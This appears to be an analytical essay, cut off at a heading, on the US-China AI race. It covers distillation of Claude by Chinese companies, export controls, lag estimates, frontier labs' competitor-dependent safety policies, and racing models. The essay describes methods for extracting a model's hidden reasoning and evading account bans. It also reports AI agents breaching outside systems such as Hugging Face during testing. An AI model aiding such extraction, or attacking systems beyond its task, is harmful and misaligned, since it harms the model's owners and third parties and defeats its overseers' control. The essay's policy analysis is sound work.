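A factory that uses AI to spot defective parts needs a model that is good enough, cheap and easy to adapt. If most of the value of AI comes from uses like this, the country that puts adequate models into the most factories, offices and machines will gain more than the country with the best model. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American companies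 with dozens of Chinese ones, each strong enough to change the economics of AI, in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

Some evidence supports this view. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Chinese models often process the most text on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country and has built power supplies for data centers faster than the United States has.

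Popularity hasn't yet brought Chinese AI companies much money, however. Lea expects the industry to remain unprofitable until perhaps 2030 because of a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models. Chinese companies also have fewer users than their fame suggests. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Serving many users also takes computing power, so the chip shortage that limits training in China limits deployment too.

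The right comparison depends on which outcome one hopes for or fears. The case for comparing deployment is strong for economic growth, since a seven-month lead at the frontier may be worth less than a cheap model that millions of businesses use. It is weak for cyberattacks, because an attacker whose model can't break into a system gains little from running a thousand copies of it, while a single copy of a better model might succeed.

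People who stress deployment often oppose a slowdown, but their argument could support one. If factories and power plants determine who wins, the United States would lose little by training new models more slowly while its businesses adopted the existing ones. The usual answer, as Qian describes it, is that the frontier is America's only advantage and the country must keep it. That answer is consistent only if the frontier lead is valuable enough to offset China's gains elsewhere, which would mean that model scores do matter.

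### Between companies and between countries

In October 2026 the three leading American companies were within about two and a half months of one another, while the best Chinese models were more than half a year behind on most broad measures. Judged by how close the competitors are, the race between companies dominates. Unreleased models don't change that unless one of the American leaders has a model its rivals can't match within months.

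On September 1, only two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had a lead over China. Kimi K3, a model from Beijing, scored 157.3 points, which put it level with Google's best public model and slightly ahead of those of xAI and Meta. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the United States would have had no measurable lead until Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public six weeks later.

The lag also differs from the time China would need to catch up. If IFP is right that the lag would be about 13 months without distillation, China would need more than seven months to catch up if it had no new models to copy.

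## How the leaders' progress reaches those behind

The two races are linked because Chinese companies receive part of what American companies gain by racing one another. For example, MiniMax was secretly collecting Claude's answers to train its own model when Anthropic released a new version of Claude to win customers from OpenAI and Google. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new version, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

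ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding close behind the leader, who blocks the wind. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the model might owe much to American technology, through smuggled chips and answers copied from American models.

### Copying a model's answers

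**Distillation** means training one AI model on the outputs of another, as the policy researcher Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. A developer writes many tasks, such as faulty programs to repair, sends them to the stronger model and saves the replies. It then trains its own model to give similar replies to the same tasks. The most valuable replies include the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model learns little about how to solve mathematics problems from the answers alone. The developer can also ask the stronger model to grade its own model's work and use the grades in training. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

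American companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers reach it through resellers, who run thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards.

Anthropic published counts for three campaigns in February 2026 and for more in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The September count for DeepSeek comes from Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). An exchange is one prompt and its reply.

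| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When | Main target or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed February 2026 | Reasoning and grading |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed February 2026 | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed February 2026 | Coding by AI agents |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Written-out reasoning, software engineering |
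| DeepSeek | Over 12 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude |

Alibaba used a fixed instruction in each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then trained three generations of its Qwen models on the results. Beyond this distillation, Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs, so an American model did some of the work of building a Chinese one.

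The counts are Anthropic's own, and they have changed a lot. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told senators in June that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges since April. The September figure, which covers an overlapping period, is more than five times as large. Alibaba would have needed about six weeks at its reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day to make up the difference, so the June count probably missed much of the traffic.

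Others besides Anthropic have made such accusations. OpenAI has said that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect its models' outputs and disguised their access by going through third parties, according to Just Security. In September the FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been mining Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024.

Critics object to how American companies describe distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls "distillation attacks" a horrible term because it could discredit a technique that universities and small companies depend on, though its writer still wants to stop Chinese companies from breaking into American services. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted practice that American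 companies have recast as theft. These objections bear on what the law should forbid, but a Chinese model would learn just as much from Claude's answers if Anthropic had sold them willingly.

### Whether American companies can stop the copying

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers and use software to detect attempts to extract it. According to the companies' own figures, reported by ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data, and testers posing as attackers at OpenAI now recover hidden reasoning in less than 1 percent of attempts, down from 54 percent.

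A 90 percent cut to Alibaba's campaign would still leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three campaigns disclosed in February combined. Anthropic has also found in its research that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. OpenAI's figure shows that its testers failed, but a company that has months to work and needs to finish a model may try harder.

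Chinese developers have adapted several times. One tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Another asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. Blocking accounts has also worked only temporarily. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. According to ASIS International, a House committee found that after American companies tightened access in response to DeepSeek's distillation, Chinese users kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries.

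Developers can also do without the hidden reasoning. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. In programming, much of what a distiller wants is already visible. When Claude repairs a customer's software, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, so the customer sees every step. A Chinese developer can save those steps, check the finished code by running it, and train on whatever works. The defenses are therefore weakest in programming, where copying may do the most to speed up later models because recursive self-improvement depends on programming.

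Stricter defenses would cost the companies business. If OpenAI demanded proof of identity from every programmer, some would switch to Anthropic or Google. The most effective measure so far may be keeping a model off general sale. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. But a company that withholds its best model gives up most of the revenue from it. Competition among American companies therefore limits how well each can protect itself against Chinese ones.

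### Methods, open models and cheaper data

Followers can learn from a leader without access to its models. Epoch AI describes researchers who gossip, change employers or work out a rival's methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about how it worked. Releasing a new kind of model also shows competitors that it can be built, which makes them more willing to spend money trying. Several companies built reasoning models after OpenAI released o1. Secrecy about methods wouldn't have prevented that, because the most important information was that such a model was possible. Trailing American companies also benefit, probably more than Chinese ones, since it is easier for Meta than for Alibaba to hire someone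 from OpenAI.

Open-weight models do less to spread progress from America to China than among Chinese companies, because the American leaders keep their best models closed. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites industry insiders who said that Moonshot had built Kimi K2.5 on the foundations of DeepSeek's V3 and that Zhipu had built GLM-5 on V3.2, but it doesn't verify these claims. One insider described a belief that months of experiments could produce less than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. If this is right, whatever DeepSeek learns by distilling Claude soon reaches its Chinese competitors, and Anthropic would gain little by stopping most distillers but not DeepSeek.

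Training data also becomes cheaper with time. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning environments, practice settings where a model attempts tasks and software scores the results. An environment might be a copy of a company's code with a list of faults to fix. According to ChinaTalk, the leading companies pay a premium for the newest environments, and suppliers often sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. American companies competing with one another thus fund environments that Chinese companies can later buy at a discount.

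Theft could have a much larger effect than any of these. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, lists industrial espionage, alongside distillation and access to chips, as a way China tries to make up for its shortage of computing power. A spy who copied a model's parameters would have the entire model, and the lag for that model would shrink to the time the theft took. Nobody can say how much espionage contributes now, since a successful theft may go unnoticed. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US government agree on security guidelines for protecting parameters and test them in one of its own facilities.

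### American chips and the rules on exporting them

A company needs chips to train on copied answers. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, to slow the training of Chinese models and limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve.

The restrictions limit China because it can't yet make enough good chips of its own. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese manufacturers lack extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, and can't make large quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need.

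Chinese companies still obtain American chips in three ways. The first is to buy some under license. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 and began to judge them case by case. The H200 is older but still powerful enough to train large models.

They can also smuggle chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and American officials and journalists have reported that DeepSeek trained a recent model on banned chips.

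Renting chips abroad was legal for years because American law covered chip sales but not remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The Commerce Department's tighter rental rules, issued late in the year, are too recent to show up in the measured lag.

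There is good evidence that chips are scarce in China. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that DeepSeek's low prices mean little while it lacks the compute to serve V4 to large numbers of customers. Anthropic reports that an executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the impact of American chips as "huge, really huge". It is harder to tell how many months the shortage has set China back. Anthropic argues that China's rapid progress doesn't count against the export controls, because much of it depends on copied American work. That may be true, but it makes the policy hard to test, because supporters can credit the controls if the gap is wide and blame leaks if it is narrow. A fairer test would be whether China's lag grows after the US government closes a particular leak, such as the rental of chips abroad.

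The main objection to export controls is that they push China to do without American technology. Chan told a House committee that limited compute and capital, together with Beijing's own priorities, have turned Chinese companies toward efficient models and practical uses, and that China is aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in chips. DW also links the controls to the many "good enough" open models that Chinese companies have released. On this view, the controls protect the American lead in the best models but also strengthen China's chip industry and spread cheap Chinese models around the world.

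Anthropic replies that Beijing's big semiconductor programs began years before the controls, and that the same cloud executive dismissed the idea that imported chips would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. The first reply is weak because an old program can still gain urgency and customers when foreign chips disappear, as DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips suggests. The projections for Huawei are a better answer. If its output falls from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's, Chinese chip-making isn't growing fast enough to replace what the controls take away, at least for the next year or so. The objection is stronger over a decade than over the months or few years that most slowdown proposals cover.

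### How many months the help is worth

The estimate by the think tank IFP starts from the lead that American compute alone would produce, which grows by 3.25 months with each doubling of the advantage, and subtracts what distillation recovers. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute and d is the number of months that distillation recovers, then

$$\text{lag in months} = 3.25 \times \log_2 R - d$$

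With R at 16 and d at 6.5, the lag is 6.5 months. IFP based its figure for d partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, in which smaller models improved sharply after training on R1's written-out reasoning. Those experiments show that distillation works, but DeepSeek was copying its own model with full access to the reasoning, which is easier than extracting Claude's reasoning through fake accounts.

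The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. The table shows how many months distillation would have to recover for the lag to be the seven months that Epoch AI measured.

| American compute relative to Chinese | Lead without distillation, in months | Months that distillation must recover |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3-fold | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| 8-fold | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 16-fold | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| 32-fold | 16.3 | 9.3 |

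The lowest ratio comes from a Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, which put the United States' share of the world's high-end computing power at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. IFP's comparison of leading companies is better because a national total is a poor guide to what the best companies can use. But if the national figures were used, compute alone would explain nearly the whole lag, and distillation would be worth less than a month.

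The value of a doubling is also uncertain. IFP took it from the past relationship between compute and capability, which may not hold as companies shift spending to new kinds of training. If a doubling were worth two months instead of 3.25, a 16-fold advantage would give an eight-month lead, and distillation would account for only one of the months China recovers.

IFP's figures also leave almost no room for any other kind of help. ChinaTalk suspects that the total is larger than 6.5 months, because Chinese companies also benefit from cheaper data, published research and theft. Adding that to its nine-month estimate of the lag would put China more than 15 months behind without American help, which requires a 27-fold advantage in compute under IFP's rule. American companies might make up the difference with better methods, or one of ChinaTalk's two figures might be too large. Elsewhere, Fist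 and colleagues at IFP use a longer lag of about eight months, which would leave five months for distillation to explain.

An estimate of several months is therefore reasonable, but 6.5 months is much too precise. The evidence that the answers help Chinese companies is stronger than the evidence for how much they help, since these companies would be unlikely to keep replacing thousands of banned accounts if the answers were of little use.

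### Anthropic's case for a lead of one to two years

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by cutting off China's illicit access to chips and models. It described two versions of 2028. In the first, governments have stopped chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad and the distillation of American models, and China doesn't match the year's most important advances until 2029 or 2030. In the second, these channels remain open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. American chips meet much of the demand inside China, so Huawei and Alibaba can put older chips into data centers abroad and win customers with cheap models that are good enough.

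Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first version. It competes with the companies it wants to restrict, and distillation lets those companies sell similar abilities without paying to develop them. Osmonbekov (2026) noted before Anthropic's stock market debut that its dispute with Alibaba raised the question of whether a lead in frontier AI can be defended at all, and that export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal. Its interest is a reason to check the claim, but the Council on Foreign Relations article also predicts that fully closing the loopholes would produce a lead of years.

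IFP's rule supports the lower end of Anthropic's range. A 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead once distillation stops, even if Chinese companies keep all the compute they have. Each halving of their compute would add 3.25 months. For the lead to reach 24 months, the leading Chinese companies would have to lose about nine-tenths of their compute relative to the American leaders. Anthropic cites a study which found that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The study compares countries rather than companies, but under the same rule, that advantage would give a lead of only 11 months.

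The upper end therefore depends on recursive self-improvement as well as on chips and copying. Anthropic expects companies with more compute to run more experiments, find better methods and increasingly have AI models do the research, so that an advantage in compute grows into a larger one in capability. A lead of 24 months is possible if self-improvement is that powerful, but about a year is more likely if its returns diminish, as skeptics expect. Even a one-year lead would take time to appear, because Alibaba keeps the transcripts it has already collected and Chinese data centers keep the chips they already have.

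## What competition does to companies' safety decisions

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both take competitors' actions into account, without specifying the competitors' countries. Under its policy, OpenAI may lower some safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it withdrew that pledge, partly because its rivals might continue. Yet in 2026 both companies stopped some training after their AI agents broke into outside systems, and OpenAI did so without any promise that its rivals would follow.

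### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as hacking or help with biological weapons. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

OpenAI may relax its safety requirements in a field if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical model in that field without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

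The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when the same danger is available elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that writes working attacks on power stations, ChatGPT's refusal to write such attacks does little to prevent them. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks.

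One weakness is that the clause compares OpenAI with its least careful rival. Suppose a rival's model refuses half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's refuses 95 percent. OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The only remaining check would be OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk. A third developer with a similar policy could then cite OpenAI's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own.

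Rivals affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. Its internal safety advisers consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when they judge whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient.

When OpenAI announced the clause, it referred only to "another frontier AI developer". A Chinese open-weight model could trigger the clause, since users can modify such a model to remove its refusals, but a careless American release could too. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk that month, but it said this was because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, not because of competition.

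### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It said it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an independent research institute.

The company replaced that promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense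 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's new promises about delay depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
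| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, clearly has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, although it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in the version it published in July.

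American and Chinese rivals affect these promises differently. OpenAI is usually within weeks of Anthropic, so it would end a "significant lead" long before any Chinese company could. The second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor near that level, so one careless Chinese company could release Anthropic from it even if every American company were careful. Anthropic recommends national regulation harmonized across countries, so it seems to have both kinds of rival in mind.

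Competition was only one of the reasons. Anthropic (2026) also found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that doesn't prove they would help someone make a weapon. Longer laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Some of the protections Anthropic had in mind may also be impossible for any single company to put in place. It cited a study by the research organization RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also pointed to a political climate that favored growth and competitiveness over safety rules.

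A company without rivals would have the same inadequate tests and face the same hackers, but it could wait for better tests and security. Anthropic was no longer willing to promise to wait, so competition probably mattered more than its place in a list of reasons suggests.

### Reports of shorter safety reviews

When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. These reports matter because they concern what OpenAI has already done, rather than what it might do under the framework's clause. But they are weak evidence that competition made its models less safe. OpenAI had begun to rely on automated tests, with slower expert investigations where needed, so a shorter review might find just as many faults. To judge whether anything was lost, one would need to know which faults the longer reviews caught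 and the shorter ones missed. Even then, one couldn't tell from the length of a review whether OpenAI was hurrying to beat a rival, or which one.

### The pauses of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says the company immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It later suspended reinforcement learning (training on scored tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

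OpenAI's second reason was that on August 7 it had determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Anthropic also paused some training, and in November it delayed its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

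These decisions are evidence that competition doesn't always override caution, but weaker evidence that companies will slow down before anything goes wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that before the incident it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. After its agents attacked other organizations, it also had selfish reasons to stop, since a second attack could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Its framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

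OpenAI's leaders were thinking about competitors even as they slowed down. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, chief scientist Jakob Pachocki spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", though he, too, named no country.

### What the pauses cost, and whether rivals slowed

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either. The frontier usually advances about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index in two weeks, far less than the error in the scores. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the pause, and the model went to the top of the index. OpenAI paused again in September and was still level with Anthropic in October.

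The full effect of the August pause may appear later. Much of Astra's training presumably came before it. A large run that OpenAI postponed that month would have contributed to a model released months afterwards. By contrast, a company that shelves a model loses sales immediately, but its research need not slow down if it keeps training.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Under the think tank IFP's rule that a doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, a company that needed 20 percent more compute for all its work would fall behind an equal rival by

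$$3.25 \times \log_2 1.2 \approx 0.9 \text{ months}$$

The real figure should be lower, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its work this way and its rivals also spend resources on monitoring. But even two or three weeks matter when the top model typically stays on top for about seven.

There is little sign that rivals slowed because OpenAI did. Anthropic also paused, but it had its own breaches to deal with, so OpenAI's example may not have been the reason. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Google and xAI released models in the week before OpenAI's August announcement, and Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. These releases depended on earlier work, so they don't prove that either company kept training at full speed.

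### An experiment with paired volunteers

Since company records can't show what managers would have done without a rival, researchers can at least test how people behave in an artificial race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as competing companies. Their main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 choices, after exclusions for reasons such as timing out or failing a comprehension test.

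In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Each choice also earned a small payment, in units worth two pence each.

| Player's choice | Payment if the rival chose Safe | Payment if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it would last nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But anyone who won or tied after playing Unsafe risked losing all their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe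 half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and neither held. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict Unsafe choices, and it didn't. In a group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other groups (about a third of a standard deviation).

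The scoring may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright. Even in the 90 percent group, that player has only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so the expected earnings are about 99 units. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7 units.

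The finding in the title comes from analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance. Most clearly, players copied each other. After a rival's Unsafe move, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In the registered analysis, which allowed each pair its own general level of recklessness, the figure fell to about 1.3 and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs whose players were both careful or both reckless throughout.

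The evidence about falling behind is even weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. This result was barely significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). But after choosing Unsafe, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers warn against reading these associations as causes, so "drives" is too strong a word for the title.

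More importantly, every player had a rival. Without a group of people developing alone, the experiment can't show whether competition made anyone less careful.

The volunteers' choices are also weak evidence of how companies would behave. The volunteers had two minutes to make each choice and competed for a £2 prize, whereas a company has lawyers, a board and months to decide. An AI company might also be less careful than the volunteers because it can harm people outside it, while they risked only their own earnings. Their choices are even weaker evidence about states, which have no fixed prize to win and must deal with many companies at home as well as rivals abroad. The Future of Life Institute, whose president criticized OpenAI's clause, funded Han's work.

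Companies' written policies resemble this copying. OpenAI's clause permits weaker safeguards after a rival's careless release, and Anthropic promises to match its competitors if all of them are careful. In a simulation based on the experiment, players who copied their rival's last move did well when the risk was high. The most successful copiers began with Unsafe when the maximum risk was 60 percent and with Safe when it was 90 percent.

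### The case for a "race to the top"

Anthropic calls competition that raises safety standards a "race to the top", in which each company has reason to match the others' improvements. It credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies later added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

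The timing fits Anthropic's account, but the company was judging its own influence, and its rivals might have written such frameworks anyway. Companies can also copy weaker terms. Anthropic introduced its promises about competitors ten months after OpenAI introduced its clause. Anthropic didn't cite OpenAI as a model, but by 2026 both leading companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what others did. Amodei now warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and his plan for a joint slowdown starts with placing outside evaluators in each company.

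Competition probably helps with some dangers more than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can switch to a competitor, so the company has a strong reason to fix the fault. If an attacker uses the company's AI against a hospital that isn't a customer, the hospital has no business to take elsewhere. It can sue, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so any damage above that amount costs the company nothing extra.

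Trout finds other reasons why AI companies might invest too little in preventing catastrophes. Safety research helps rivals who didn't pay for it, and a disaster at one company would damage every company's reputation, so each suffers only part of the harm from its own carelessness. Trout works for an AI insurer that would benefit from his proposal to make such insurance compulsory, but the distinction between customers and outsiders doesn't depend on that proposal.

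The attack on Hugging Face fits this account fairly well. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside organization during the company's own testing, not while working for a customer, and OpenAI adopted its strictest measures only afterwards. Publicity may have given OpenAI a reason to be careful that it previously lacked. If so, reputation can limit repeated accidents but may fail to prevent the first one, which could be catastrophic.

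### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most useful evidence would be a record of how long each company tested each model, what its testers found, and how close its nearest rival was at the time. If competition weakens safety, companies should test less when a rival is about to overtake them and release more models with known faults. If it strengthens safety, customers should move to companies with better safeguards, and rivals should copy those safeguards even when doing so delays a release. Both could happen at once, since Trout's reasoning implies that competition should lead companies to protect customers better while neglecting outsiders. An average of all safety measures could therefore hide both effects.

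Pauses can also show how competition affects safety decisions. If OpenAI published the contracts it lost and the training time it gave up in August and September, others could judge whether customers had punished it for being careful. A rival that slowed after OpenAI's announcement, without an incident of its own, would be better evidence of a race to the top than one that slowed after its own agents had attacked someone.

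A better experiment would assign some volunteers to develop alone and others to compete, and would make some of the harm fall on people outside the race. It could then measure the effect of having a rival, which the existing experiment held constant.

The same company records could show whether American or Chinese rivals put more pressure on a company's safety decisions. If OpenAI cut testing short before releases by Anthropic or Google but not before equally threatening releases by DeepSeek or Moonshot, the main pressure would be domestic competition. If it cut testing just as much before the Chinese releases, a rule that covered only American companies would leave some of the pressure in place.

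## A model of companies racing under a shared danger

Company records do not yet show how rivals affect safety decisions, but economists can calculate how companies would behave if each cared only about its own profits and a catastrophe would ruin them all. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the most detailed calculation, a rule that slowed every company equally would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent, but most of the inputs are assumed.

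### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

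A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All choose the same safety, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

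$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers safety because a team that will probably lose gains little by being careful. Safety also depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so five companies with an enmity of 0.4 would take the same risks as two countries with an enmity of 1.

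The danger usually grows when teams know more about one another. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas when e is 1 and μ is 2. With μ at 2, differences in capability can change a score by up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
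| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about the teams' capabilities has to plan for an average race, in which a small cut in safety rarely changes the winner. But if a team knows that a rival is just behind, it knows that a small cut could decide the race. When all the teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader with a tiny lead takes almost no precautions.

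Only the nearest rival matters under that rule. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were level in October 2026, would weaken each other's safety far more than a Chinese company half a year behind would. However, the model assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, and an American company might fear a Chinese company's success more than another American company's.

Adding teams can make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

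Teams in this model choose their level of safety once, and the race ends immediately. The model therefore can't show how many months a race saves or what a slowdown would be worth.

### Choosing a speed

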